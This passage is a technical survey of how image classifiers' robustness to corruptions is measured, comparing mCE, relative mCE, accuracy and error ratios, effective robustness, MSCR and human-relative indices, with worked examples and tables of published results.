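The robustness index has a highest value of 1. An AlexNet trained on clean images has a mean accuracy of 85.250% and a coefficient of variation of 2.276%, so its index is $82.974/87.526=0.948$.

Most of the 68 corrupted sets contain two-factor corruptions, which apply two changes in sequence to the same image. Dai and Berleant (2021), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, introduced them because real images often have several faults at once. A drone's camera may shake in fog, and a traffic sign may be dirty and tilted. Dai and Berleant combined salt-and-pepper noise at three strengths with either Gaussian noise at three strengths or rotation by up to 60 degrees in either direction.

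They applied each pair in both orders, because the order changes the result. Gaussian noise applied after salt-and-pepper noise alters the black and white specks, which stay pure black and white if the Gaussian noise is applied first. ImageNet-C doesn't combine corruptions, apart from the light JPEG compression of its files. Wang and colleagues list one later set, Continuously Changing Corruptions, that also combines corruption types in pairs.

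The two-factor images are a useful addition, but the index is harder to defend, as the results for the three networks trained on clean images show.

| Network | Mean accuracy | Coefficient of variation | Lowest accuracy on any set | ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 85.3% | 2.28% | 83.2% | 0.948 |
| ResNet-50 | 88.6% | 2.56% | 85.5% | 0.944 |
| VGG-19 | 91.1% | 3.98% | 86.4% | 0.916 |

The ASI ranks the networks in the reverse order of their accuracy. No severe failure by VGG-19 justifies this ranking, since even its worst result is better than the worst result of either other network. Its spread is large mainly because it reaches 94.9% accuracy on the easier images.

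Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by $A$ shows what the index rewards:

$$\mathrm{ASI}=\frac{1-q}{1+q},\qquad q=\frac{CV}{A}=\frac{100\,\sigma}{A^2}.$$

If the spread $\sigma$ is zero, the index is 1 regardless of accuracy. A program that answers "frog" to every image gets 10% on every balanced ten-class test set, so it gets a perfect score. The index can also fall when a model improves. A model with 80% accuracy on each of two test sets has an ASI of 1. If its accuracy rises to 90% on one set and stays at 80% on the other, its ASI drops to 0.87. The mCE doesn't have this defect, because making fewer errors always lowers it.

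The problem also occurs with real networks. In 2021, Dai and Berleant trained a second ResNet-50 on images with salt-and-pepper noise followed by Gaussian noise. Its accuracy ranged from 81.7% to 82.2% over the 69 sets, while the ResNet-50 trained on clean images never fell below 85.5%. The noise-trained network is therefore less accurate on every set, but its ASI is 0.997, compared with 0.944 for the network trained on clean images.

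Dai and Berleant acknowledge some of the index's weaknesses, including the effect of extreme values on the mean and its possible sensitivity to small changes. But in both comparisons they work through, one classifier is both more accurate and steadier, so neither comparison involves a trade-off between the two. Their earlier approach was better. It plotted mean accuracy against the coefficient of variation and showed each model's lowest and highest accuracy. A tester who worries about occasional failures can report the mean alongside the accuracy on the worst corruption type.

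The 2021 experiments also suggested that training on two-factor images makes networks steadier. Averaged over the three networks, the coefficient of variation was 2.94% with clean training images and 1.42% with two-factor ones, while mean accuracy fell by about a point. But the training and test images shared some corruptions at the same strength, so the result is little evidence of how the networks would handle unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ImageNet-C test corruptions and ask researchers who do it to say so clearly.

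### Black-box indices and internal measures

The mCE, plain accuracy and the ASI are all black-box indices. They are calculated from a model's right and wrong answers, so they work on the same scale for very different kinds of model. Other measures of robustness require access to the model's internals.

The CLEVER score, which a team at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab presented in 2018, is one of these. It estimates adversarial robustness as the size of the smallest change to an image that could change the model's answer. The calculation uses gradients, which show how quickly the score for each class changes as the pixels change. Suppose the winning class leads the runner-up by 2, and gradients sampled around the image suggest that the lead can shrink by at most 4 per unit of change. Any change smaller than 2/4, or 0.5, should then leave the answer unchanged. The sample may miss the steepest gradient,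 so the score doesn't guarantee this. It also describes a worst case, so it doesn't measure average accuracy in fog or blur.

In *Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models*, Ho, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) tried to predict performance on ImageNet-C without using any corrupted images. They argued that a fixed test set covers only a small part of what can happen to an image, and that researchers may end up tuning their models to it. Their method removes a network's last layer and records the features, which are the numbers that layer uses to compute the class scores. A clustering program then groups clean images with similar features, without using their labels.

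Ho and colleagues judge the clusters by purity, the share of images that belong to the most common class in their cluster. If one cluster holds five dogs and a cat, and another holds three cats and a dog, eight of the ten images count, and the purity is 80%. Dividing this by the model's clean accuracy, say 90%, gives an indicator of 0.89. Over 12 networks, the indicator accounted for 87% of the variation ($R^2=0.87$) in the ratio of accuracy on corrupted images to clean accuracy. A simpler measure, the overlap between distances within classes and distances between classes, did not work well.

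The result comes from only 12 networks, ten of them convolutional. Both quantities are also divided by clean accuracy, which can create some correlation by itself. Until someone tests the indicator on many new models, it is better used as a quick first check than as a replacement for testing on corrupted images.

Internal access is more clearly useful for finding the *cause* of a failure. The 75 error rates show which corruptions a model fails on, which an mCE of 77% does not, and the wrong answers may offer a clue to the cause, for example if the network labels nearly every image a bottle. But neither reveals what went wrong inside the network. Two models can give identical answers for different reasons, and every black-box index will then be the same for both.

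Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, looked inside a ResNet-18 for causes of its errors on corrupted images. They gave it clean and corrupted versions of the same images and measured how much each internal feature changed, relative to the change in the image. Later layers had a smaller share of stable features. They then switched off half of the pathways in the first stage and retrained only a final layer on clean images. The network lost less accuracy under corruption when they kept the most stable half than when they kept the least stable half. This is good evidence that unstable early features contribute to the errors, but the user of a hosted service can't run this experiment because it requires changing the network.

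A black-box tester can still learn something about causes by designing images for the purpose. Eisenberg and colleagues did this with Waterbirds, a set of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. On 1,000 test images, their model's accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 70.5% with all the regions it normally uses. It rose to 78.1% when they blanked out the background and fell to 30.3% when they left only the background. The background was evidently misleading the model. A tester can run a similar test on any service that accepts images, but a standard corruption set provides neither a guess about the cause nor the new images needed to check it.

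### How models rank

The first mCE ranking, from 2019, is now mainly of historical interest.

| Model | Clean error | mCE | CE for brightness | CE for frosted glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 57% | 89% |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 81.6% | 61% | 94% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 69% | 91% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 68% | 98% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5% | 75% | 99% |
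| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4% | 97% | 103% |

Models with fewer clean errors generally have a lower mCE, with two exceptions. ResNet-18 has a lower mCE than VGG-19 despite more clean errors, and SqueezeNet, a very small network, has a higher mCE than AlexNet despite slightly fewer. Nearly half of SqueezeNet's excess over 100% comes from JPEG compression, where its CE is 134%. Without that corruption, its average would be 102.4%. Progress also varied widely across corruption types. ResNet-50 makes 43% fewer errors than AlexNet on brightness changes but only 11% fewer on frosted glass.

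Wang and colleagues tested much newer networks against the same reference. Many of these are transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. The table shows some of their results on ImageNet-C. A network's parameters are the numbers it learns in training. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet.

| Model | Extra training images | Parameters | mCE | Accuracy on corrupted images |
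|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiTv2-L | ImageNet-21k | 304 million | 28.59% | 77.83% |
| ViT-L/14 | WIT-400M and ImageNet-12k | 304 million | 35.19% | 72.35% |
| BEiTv2-B | ImageNet-21k | 87 million | 37.51% | 70.76% |
| MViTv2-L | none | 218 million | 41.91% | 67.24% |
| MaxViT-B | none | 119 million | 46.45% | 63.51% |
| ResNeXt-101 | none | 127 million | 52.89% | 58.57% |
| ResNet-101 | none | 45 million | 56.65% | 55.37% |
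| ResNet-152 | none | 60 million | 56.95% | 55.05% |
| ResNet-50 | none | 26 million | 67.98% | 46.40% |

The best network here averages well under a third as many errors as AlexNet across the corruption types. The transformers do best, and size alone doesn't explain their lead, since MaxViT-B beats the slightly larger ResNeXt-101 by more than six points. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the networks' training also differed.

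According to the survey, mCE improves steadily up to about 100 million parameters and very little after that. The networks trained without extra images fit this pattern. MViTv2-L has four times as many parameters as MViTv2-B, but its mCE is only 2.6 points better. The networks trained with extra images fit it less well. BEiTv2-L is nearly nine points better than BEiTv2-B, and ViT-L/16 has an mCE of 39.71%, compared with 61.77% for the smaller ViT-B/16. Large networks may need more images to benefit from their size.

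A small network can also do well if it learns from a larger one. BiT-50, trained to imitate BiT-152, has an mCE of 52.79% with 26 million parameters. A BiT-152 with 937 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet, has a worse mCE of 58.93%.

Wang and colleagues point out that web collections such as WIT-400M may already contain corruptions similar to those in the test, or even the test photographs. If so, a low mCE for a model trained on such a collection would partly reflect earlier exposure to the test material.

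The 2026 results of Yang and colleagues show how much training matters for a single architecture. Their method, Suppress and Diversify, keeps the internal pathways that corruption disturbs least and adds altered copies of them during training. These are the mCEs on ImageNet-C with all 1,000 classes.

| Model | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-base, newer training recipe | 53.6% | 50.7% |
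| ResNet-50, newer training recipe | 66.5% | 61.5% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 71.7% | 68.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 72.4% |
| VGG-19 | 81.6% | 79.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 86.2% | 84.9% |

The ordinary ResNet-50 has the same mCE as in 2019, so the scale is presumably the same too. A newer training recipe lowers mCE by 10.2 points, more than twice the reduction from the new method and twice that from switching to the wider network. The new method also lowers the ordinary ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 75.7% to 74.5%.

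For transformers and some other recent designs, Yang and colleagues used ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The method lowered MambaOut-femto's mCE from 60.0% to 57.6%, hardly changed ViT-Tiny's (76.2% to 76.1%), and slightly raised EfficientFormer-L1's (73.7% to 74.4%).

These scores shouldn't be ranked with the others. ViT-Tiny's 76.2% and ResNet-50's 76.7% come from different tests, so the small gap between them doesn't mean the two networks are about equally robust. MobileViT-S shows how different the scales are. It classifies 85.4% of the clean ImageNet-100 images correctly, yet its mCE of 88.8% is worse than MobileNetV2's on the full set, even though MobileNetV2's clean accuracy there is only 71.4%.

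Cutting the number of classes changes the error rates of both the tested model and the reference, but not necessarily in proportion. Suppose that with 1,000 classes, the tested model misclassifies 60% of corrupted images and the reference 80%, for a ratio of 75%. With 100 classes, the error rates might fall to 30% and 50%, for a ratio of 60%. Dividing the new 30% by the old 80% would wrongly give 37.5%. Anyone computing an mCE on a subset of classes therefore has to measure the reference model's errors on the same images, with the same list of labels.

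## Separating robustness from clean accuracy

A model that recognises clean photographs better usually recognises corrupted ones better too. A lower mCE may therefore reflect only better recognition in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich saw this when they had a ResNet-50 classify ten crops of each image and average the predictions. The network became more accurate, but its mCE improved by no more than the gain in accuracy would explain.

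The simplest remedy is to compare models with the same clean accuracy. ResNeXt-50 and DenseNet-161 both have a clean error of 22.9%, and their mCEs are 68.2% and 66.4%, so clean accuracy can't explain DenseNet's small lead. But few pairs match this closely, and researchers have proposed several ways to adjust for differences in clean accuracy.

### Relative mCE

The relative mCE counts only the errors that corruption adds. For model $f$ and corruption type $c$, the relative corruption error is

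$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)},$$

and the relative mCE is its average over the 15 types. The formula in the 2019 paper lacks the inner brackets, so a reader might subtract the clean error once instead of at every severity. The published results settle the matter. On JPEG compression, ResNet-50's average error is about 46.7% and AlexNet's is 60.7%. Subtracting the clean error at each severity gives $(46.7-23.9)/(60.7-43.5)$, or 133%, which matches the published 132% apart from rounding. Subtracting it once from each sum would give 81%.

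| Model | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5% | 123.3% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 103.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4% | 84.6% |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell by 23 points while relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy on clean images explained most of the progress on corrupted images, and that robustness itself had barely changed. This conclusion applies only to the step from AlexNet to ResNet, since DenseNet and ResNeXt networks improved on both measures.

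DenseNet-121 is the clearest case because it makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but has a lower mCE and a much lower relative mCE. Better recognition in general therefore can't explain its lower error on corrupted images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, by Taori and colleagues, reports the same pattern on its own set of 38 corruptions. DenseNet-121 averaged 43.5% accuracy on corrupted images and ResNet-50 averaged 41.6%, although ResNet-50 was 1.7 points more accurate on clean ones.

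The relative mCE depends even more on AlexNet than the ordinary mCE does. AlexNet's error rises by only 13.0 points for brightness changes but by 48.8 for impulse noise, so an extra point of error on brightness counts nearly four times as much as one on impulse noise, compared with 1.6 times in the ordinary mCE. For ResNet-50, however, the weights happen to make little difference. Its average error rises by about 37 points and AlexNet's by 35.4, an unweighted ratio of 105%.

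### A classifier that always gives the same answer

Suppose a program answers "bottle" to every image. On ImageNet's 1,000 equally common classes, its error is 99.9% on both clean and corrupted images. Because corruption doesn't raise the error, the program's relative mCE is zero, a far better score than that of any network in the table. Its ordinary mCE is about 129%, which correctly ranks it as worse than AlexNet.

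Comparing networks by how much their error rises under corruption can favor those with lower clean accuracy. AlexNet already gets 43.5% of clean images wrong, so its error can rise by at most 56.5 points, while ResNet-50's can rise by 76.1. If a corruption is so severe that both networks fail almost completely, ResNet-50 will have the larger rise because it started with higher accuracy. This may explain some of the apparent lack of progress from AlexNet to ResNet.

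### Dividing by clean accuracy

Another approach is to divide a model's average accuracy on corrupted images by its clean accuracy. A model with 80% clean accuracy and 60% corrupted accuracy has a ratio of 75%. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (2021) does this for video classifiers, because their accuracy depends strongly on settings such as frame rate and clip length. The benchmark still ranks models by their average accuracy on corrupted videos and reports the ratio alongside it. This seems sensible, because the "bottle" program has a ratio of 100%.

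Another adjustment is to divide the average error on corrupted data by the clean error, as *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) does in its benchmark for models that estimate sensor readings. These adjustments lead to different conclusions about AlexNet and ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 figures below are approximate because they are calculated from its published CEs.

| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | More robust by this measure |
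|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 56.5% | 76.1% | – |
| Average accuracy on ImageNet-C | 21.1% | 39% | – |
| Fall in accuracy | 35.4 points | 37 points | AlexNet, slightly |
| Corrupted accuracy ÷ clean accuracy | 37% | 51% | ResNet-50 |
| Corrupted error ÷ clean error | 1.8 | 2.6 | AlexNet |

So the claim that robustness barely changed depends on using subtraction rather than a ratio. ResNet-50 looks like a large improvement with the accuracy ratio and a large decline with the error ratio. Each calculation relies on a different assumption about how much accuracy a better model should lose, and none of the three includes a test of its assumption against other models.

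*CHAOS* (2025), a benchmark for models that read charts, combines the accuracy ratio with clean performance. When two models lose the same number of points, the one with lower clean accuracy gets the lower score. This score is reasonable as an overall grade, but it partly restores the influence of clean accuracy, which a separate robustness measure is supposed to remove.

*Reliable Virtual Sensing* has a more useful safeguard: it reports the clean error, the corrupted error and their ratio, and includes a predictor that always outputs the average of the training data. An image benchmark could easily add a classifier that always predicts the same class. If that classifier came first on any measure, the measure would need to be reported alongside another.

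### The MSCR metric

Both the drop and the ratio depend on how strong the corruptions are, and the strengths in ImageNet-C were chosen by hand. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Vock and colleagues, 2022) derives the strength from the dataset. Its metric is called minimal separation corruption robustness (MSCR).

They first find the two most similar images with different labels, where the distance between two images is the largest difference in any single colour value. Half of that distance is the noise limit, $\varepsilon_{\min}$. They then add random noise to every test image, changing each colour value by at most $\varepsilon_{\min}$, and compute

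$$\text{MSCR}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{noisy}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}}.$$

This is the accuracy ratio minus one, but the noise limit gives it a clearer meaning. Because the noise covers at most half the distance between the closest images of different classes, the noisy versions of one class can't overlap with those of another. A perfect classifier could still tell them apart, so any loss of accuracy is avoidable in theory.

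For CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is 0.106 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 27 of the 255 steps in an ordinary colour value. Siedel and colleagues trained the same kind of network with different amounts of noise and averaged the results over 20 runs.

| Maximum noise in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with test noise up to $\varepsilon_{\min}$ | MSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91.7% | 59.3% | −35.4% |
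| 0.05 | 90.4% | 83.8% | −7.3% |
| 0.07 | 88.6% | 88.3% | −0.4% |
| 0.106 | 86.1% | 88.2% | +2.5% |
| 0.15 | 82.0% | 84.2% | +2.7% |

The MSCR rises steadily with training noise, as expected if this training makes a network more robust. A value above zero means that the network does better on noisy images than on clean ones. According to Siedel and colleagues, this can happen because misclassified images tend to lie close to the boundary between classes, where a little noise may push them to the correct side.

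But the network with the best MSCR is a poor choice even for noisy images. It classifies 84.2% of them correctly, while the network trained with noise up to 0.07 classifies 88.3% correctly despite its lower MSCR. The constant classifier has an MSCR of exactly zero, which is supposed to mean that a classifier is as robust as the dataset allows.

The noise limit may also matter less than the theory suggests. Siedel and colleagues saw no sudden drop in accuracy once the noise exceeded $\varepsilon_{\min}$, and they acknowledge that other noise levels would work too. They recommend testing with the actual corruptions when these are known. In addition, a single pair of images sets the limit for the whole dataset, so if two nearly identical photographs had different labels, the noise would be close to zero and almost every model would score well.

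### Effective robustness

In 2020, Taori and colleagues used the results of many other models to estimate how much accuracy a model should lose, instead of assuming an amount. They developed the method mainly for new, unaltered photographs, but it works the same way for corruptions.

In a comparison of two models, model A has 80% accuracy on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted set, which contains new or altered images. Model B has 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on both sets but loses 14 percentage points, while A loses only 5. Judging whether either loss is unusual requires knowing how ordinary models with 80% and 90% accuracy on the standard set perform on the shifted set.

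The usual relation is closest to a straight line after a logit transformation,

$$\operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x},$$

where $x$ is an accuracy between 0 and 1. The fraction is the odds of a correct answer, so 80% accuracy means odds of 4 to 1. On this scale, going from 90% to 95% is a much bigger step than going from 50% to 55%, which reflects how hard it is to remove the last errors. The fitted line gives the expected accuracy on shifted images:

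$$\beta(x)=\operatorname{expit}\big(w\operatorname{logit}(x)+b\big).$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept of the line, and expit converts the result back to an accuracy. Taori and colleagues fit the line only to standard models, meaning those trained on the usual ImageNet training set without any special method for robustness. A model's effective robustness is the height of its result above the line:

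$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big).$$

To finish the example, assume that the shift halves an ordinary model's odds of a correct answer ($w=1$, $b=-\ln 2$).

| | Clean accuracy | Odds | Expected odds after the shift | Expected accuracy | Actual accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 75% | +8.3 points |
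| Model B | 90% | 9 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 81.8% | 76% | −5.8 points |

A does better than expected and B does worse. The assumed baseline affects the sizes of the two scores but hardly affects their order, because A would rank above B with any baseline that rises by more than one point between 80% and 90% clean accuracy.

The odds also support the view that ResNet-50 was more accurate than AlexNet but not much more robust. Between clean images and ImageNet-C, AlexNet's odds fall from 1.30 to 0.27 and ResNet-50's from about 3.2 to 0.64, so both networks keep roughly a fifth of their clean odds. The "bottle" program also no longer ranks first. With 1,000 classes, its clean accuracy is 0.1% and the halved-odds baseline predicts 0.05%, so its effective robustness is practically zero. With ten classes, though, the baseline predicts 5.3% for a program that gets 10%, because the fitted line continues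 below the accuracy of random guessing. The fit therefore shouldn't be used for models that weak.

A method with positive effective robustness might still lower accuracy on both clean and shifted images, so it isn't necessarily useful. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted images from adding the method to a model. This measure is unrelated to relative mCE, despite the similar name. Their corruption results include methods that raise accuracy on shifted images and methods that lower it.

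| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy on corrupted images | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 76.1% | 41.6% | – |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | +16.7 points |
| Training against adversarial attacks | 62.4% | 32.4% | −9.2 points |

DeepAugment and AugMix barely change clean accuracy, so any sensible baseline predicts about the same corrupted accuracy with and without them, and nearly all of the 16.7-point gain counts as effective robustness. The adversarially trained network has an effective robustness of +5.6 points, measured against the 26.8% that a line through AlexNet and ResNet-18 predicts for a model with its clean accuracy, but it is less accurate than the standard ResNet-50 on both clean and corrupted images.

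### The choice of baseline models

Effective robustness depends on which models determine the line. In the same results, VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have almost equal clean accuracy (69.0% and 69.8%), but VGG-11 classifies 28.6% of corrupted images correctly and ResNet-18 classifies 35.0%. For ResNet-50, a line through AlexNet and VGG-11 predicts 34.0%, while a line through AlexNet and ResNet-18 predicts 44.1%. ResNet-50's actual 41.6% is therefore 7.6 points above the first prediction and 2.5 points below the second.

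Two models are far too few for a baseline, and Taori and colleagues used 78 standard models. Adding models makes the baseline steadier but doesn't remove the differences between architectures. If most of the baseline models are old, a new architecture may seem unusually robust when it is only typical of its generation. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* notes that the baseline might depend on architecture as well as clean accuracy.

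Research on adversarial robustness has a similar problem. *VanillaBench* (2026) measures how much lower clean accuracy is for robust models than for ordinary ones. In all four of its test settings, the gap was smaller when the ordinary model had a matching architecture than when it was the best one available. Part of the accuracy loss that seemed to come from robustness was therefore due to a difference in architecture.

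How well a straight line fits also varies considerably with the corruption, according to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). The paper reports that many corruptions follow a line more closely on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C. Fitting a separate line for each corruption type and publishing the scatter around it is therefore safer. A model three points above the line is unremarkable if ordinary models are often five points away from it.

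### Models with different training data

The baseline becomes harder to interpret when models learn from different image datasets. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compares ordinary ImageNet classifiers with CLIP models, which learn from captioned images and classify a new image by matching it to class descriptions. Earlier studies had reported exceptional effective robustness for CLIP models.

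Shi and colleagues used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set and compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images. The YFCC models seemed more robust when clean accuracy was measured on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when it was measured on a test set drawn from YFCC. This happens because a model tends to score lower on a clean test set that doesn't resemble its training data. The baseline then predicts a low accuracy on the shifted set, so a normal accuracy there looks like robustness.

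Their repair is to predict shifted accuracy from both clean test sets together. If $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on the two sets, the baseline is

$$\beta(x,y)=\operatorname{expit}\big(w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b\big),$$

which is a plane instead of a line. They fitted it to models trained on either collection or on mixtures of the two. The table shows average effective robustness, in points, over four shifted test sets, with LAION, another collection of captioned images, in place of YFCC.

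| Training data | Baseline from ImageNet accuracy | Baseline from both accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| LAION | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| Both | +3.32 | +0.16 |

On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation between models ($R^2=0.216$), and the two accuracies together explained 98%. Adding a second predictor can never worsen the fit to the same models, so models that Shi and colleagues left out of the fit provide better evidence. For publicly available CLIP models trained on LAION, effective robustness on ImageNet-R fell from 39.8 points to 7.5 when both accuracies were used.

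I think the result is a convincing criticism of the single baseline, but a weaker reason to dismiss the benefits of web data.

A model whose training data includes sketches and paintings may recognise them better, which is a real gain for the user. Using the two-set baseline, we attribute that gain to the training data rather than to an unusual ability to cope with unfamiliar images.

The repair requires the tester to know what data each model was trained on, which is impossible when that data is private. Each collection also needs its own labelled test set, and Shi and colleagues had to generate labels for YFCC and LAION automatically by matching captions to class names. They tested no corruptions and warn that some corruptions don't follow the usual line even for models with the same training data.

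### Which measure answers which question

| Question | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Which model should we deploy? | accuracy on the expected mix of clean and corrupted images |
| Did a method make this model more robust? | clean and corrupted accuracy of the same model with and without the method |
| Is this model unusually robust for its clean accuracy? | effective robustness, with the baseline models named |
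| How much accuracy does corruption cost this model? | the fall in accuracy, next to the clean accuracy |

There is no reason to remove clean accuracy from the score when choosing a model for deployment, since users benefit from a correct answer whatever its cause. In the example of models A and B, B is the better choice on both test sets, even though A has higher effective robustness.

A ResNet-18 experiment by Yang and colleagues shows how the answers can differ. Their training method measures how much corruption changes a network's internal features, and they tried several ways of measuring this.

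| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Without the method | 69.2% | 32.9% |
| With SVCCA | 69.6% | 33.2% |
| With CKA | 68.6% | 34.8% |
| With the $l_1$ norm | 67.4% | 36.8% |

The $l_1$ version gains the most on corrupted images, so it is the strongest evidence that the method can improve robustness. But it loses 1.8 points on clean images and gains 3.9 on corrupted ones, so it is more accurate overall than the original network only if more than about 32% of the images it receives are corrupted to the degree found in ImageNet-C. The threshold is 38% when it is compared with the SVCCA version. For a service that receives mostly clear photographs, SVCCA is the better choice despite its tiny gain in robustness. Yang and colleagues chose CKA as a compromise.

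Judging a method requires a comparison that keeps the architecture, training data and training recipe the same. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) pairs each modified forecasting model with its unmodified version, because a model can score above a fitted baseline while its actual performance gets worse. The paired comparison doesn't require a fitted baseline, so it is more dependable when only a few models are available.

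A tester who sees only a hosted model's answers can calculate every measure in the table, as long as the clean and corrupted images come from the same photographs. Effective robustness is the hardest measure to interpret in this setting because the owner may not disclose the training data. A high score could then come from either the model or a poorly matched baseline.

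## Measuring against human performance

The mCE compares a model with AlexNet, and effective robustness compares it with a line fitted to other networks. Neither comparison shows whether a person could have recognised the object in a badly corrupted image. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) object in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that dividing by a reference model's errors only replaces one arbitrary scale with another, because the result depends on that model's peculiarities.

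Comparing a classifier with people makes its errors easier to interpret. If a classifier labels a foggy image of a dog "truck", the error should count against it when most people can still see the dog, but is much weaker evidence of a fault when people can only guess.

Xu and colleagues reanalysed laboratory data in which people sorted distorted images into 16 classes, with four people for each distortion at each strength. People did better than chance in 54 of the 65 conditions. Their accuracy in the other 11 was statistically no different from guessing, and Xu and colleagues left those conditions out when comparing models with people.

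### A continuous scale of visible change

Comparing people and models across a range of corruption strengths requires a common scale. The corruption programs' settings don't provide one, because the same brightness setting can wash out a bright photograph and make a dark one easier to see. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures a corruption's strength by its effect on each image.

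They use Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the original's visual information a person could still extract from the altered version. It relies on statistical models of photographs and of human vision, so nobody has to look at the images. A VIF of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a change that improves the picture can give a higher value. For a clean image $x$ and its corrupted version $x'$, the visible change is

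$$\Delta_v(x,x')=\max\big(0,\,1-\text{VIF}(x,x')\big).$$

The measure of lost visual information runs from 0, for no loss, to 1, for total loss. In one example, a trace of frost on a photograph gives 0.005, and two heavier coatings give 0.71 and 0.96.

Visually continuous corruption robustness (VCR) is a model's average accuracy when every degree of visible change counts equally:

$$\mathcal{R}_a=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\text{Uniform}(0,1)}\Big[\mathbb{P}\big(f(x')=y \mid \Delta_v(x,x')=v\big)\Big].$$

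To estimate it for one corruption type, the tester goes through these steps:

1. Pick a random photograph and a random setting from the corruption's whole range, instead of one of five fixed settings.
2. Corrupt the photograph and compute the visible change.
3. Check the model's answer and put the result in one of 40 equal bins along the scale from 0 to 1.
4. Compute the share of correct answers in every bin that has enough images.
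5. Fit a smooth curve that starts at the clean accuracy and never rises. The area under it is the estimate.

The images don't have to be spread evenly along the scale. Suppose a model classifies 80% of images correctly in the lower half of the scale and 30% in the upper half, and four-fifths of the test images fall in the upper half. A plain average over the images gives 40%, while the area under the curve is 55%. Accuracy is less certain in a bin with few images, but the bin keeps its full weight in the area.

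Weighting every degree of visible change equally is still a choice. Shen and colleagues suggest other weights when the application calls for them, such as more weight on heavy snow for a system that will operate in the Arctic.

They also compute the same area for prediction consistency, the share of images that the model classifies the same way before and after corruption. Like perturbation robustness, this measure requires no true labels, and a consistent model can still be inaccurate.

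### The two human-relative indices

The tester draws one accuracy curve for people, $s^h(v)$, and one for the model, $s^m(v)$. Let $A^h$ and $A^m$ be the areas under them. Two further areas measure where each side is ahead:

$$A^{h>m}=\int_0^1\max\big(0,s^h(v)-s^m(v)\big)\,dv,\qquad A^{m>h}=\int_0^1\max\big(0,s^m(v)-s^h(v)\big)\,dv.$$

The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) and the Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) are

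$$\text{HMRI}=1-\frac{A^{h>m}}{A^h},\qquad \text{MRSI}=\frac{A^{m>h}}{A^m}.$$

An HMRI of 1 means the model is at least as accurate as people at every point on the scale, and an MRSI of 0 means it is never more accurate than they are. The two curves below are invented, and each is flat within every fifth of the scale so that the areas are simple averages.

| Visible change | People | Model | People's lead | Model's lead |
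|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 90% | 95% | 0 | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 90% | 85% | 5 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 85% | 70% | 15 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 75% | 50% | 25 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 20% | 25% | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 72% | 65% | 9 | 2 |

The HMRI is $1-9/72=0.875$ and the MRSI is $2/65=0.031$. Dividing 65 by 72 would give 0.90, because the model's lead on nearly clean and nearly ruined images would offset part of its deficit in between. The HMRI's main advantage over an ordinary model-to-human ratio is that it prevents this offsetting.

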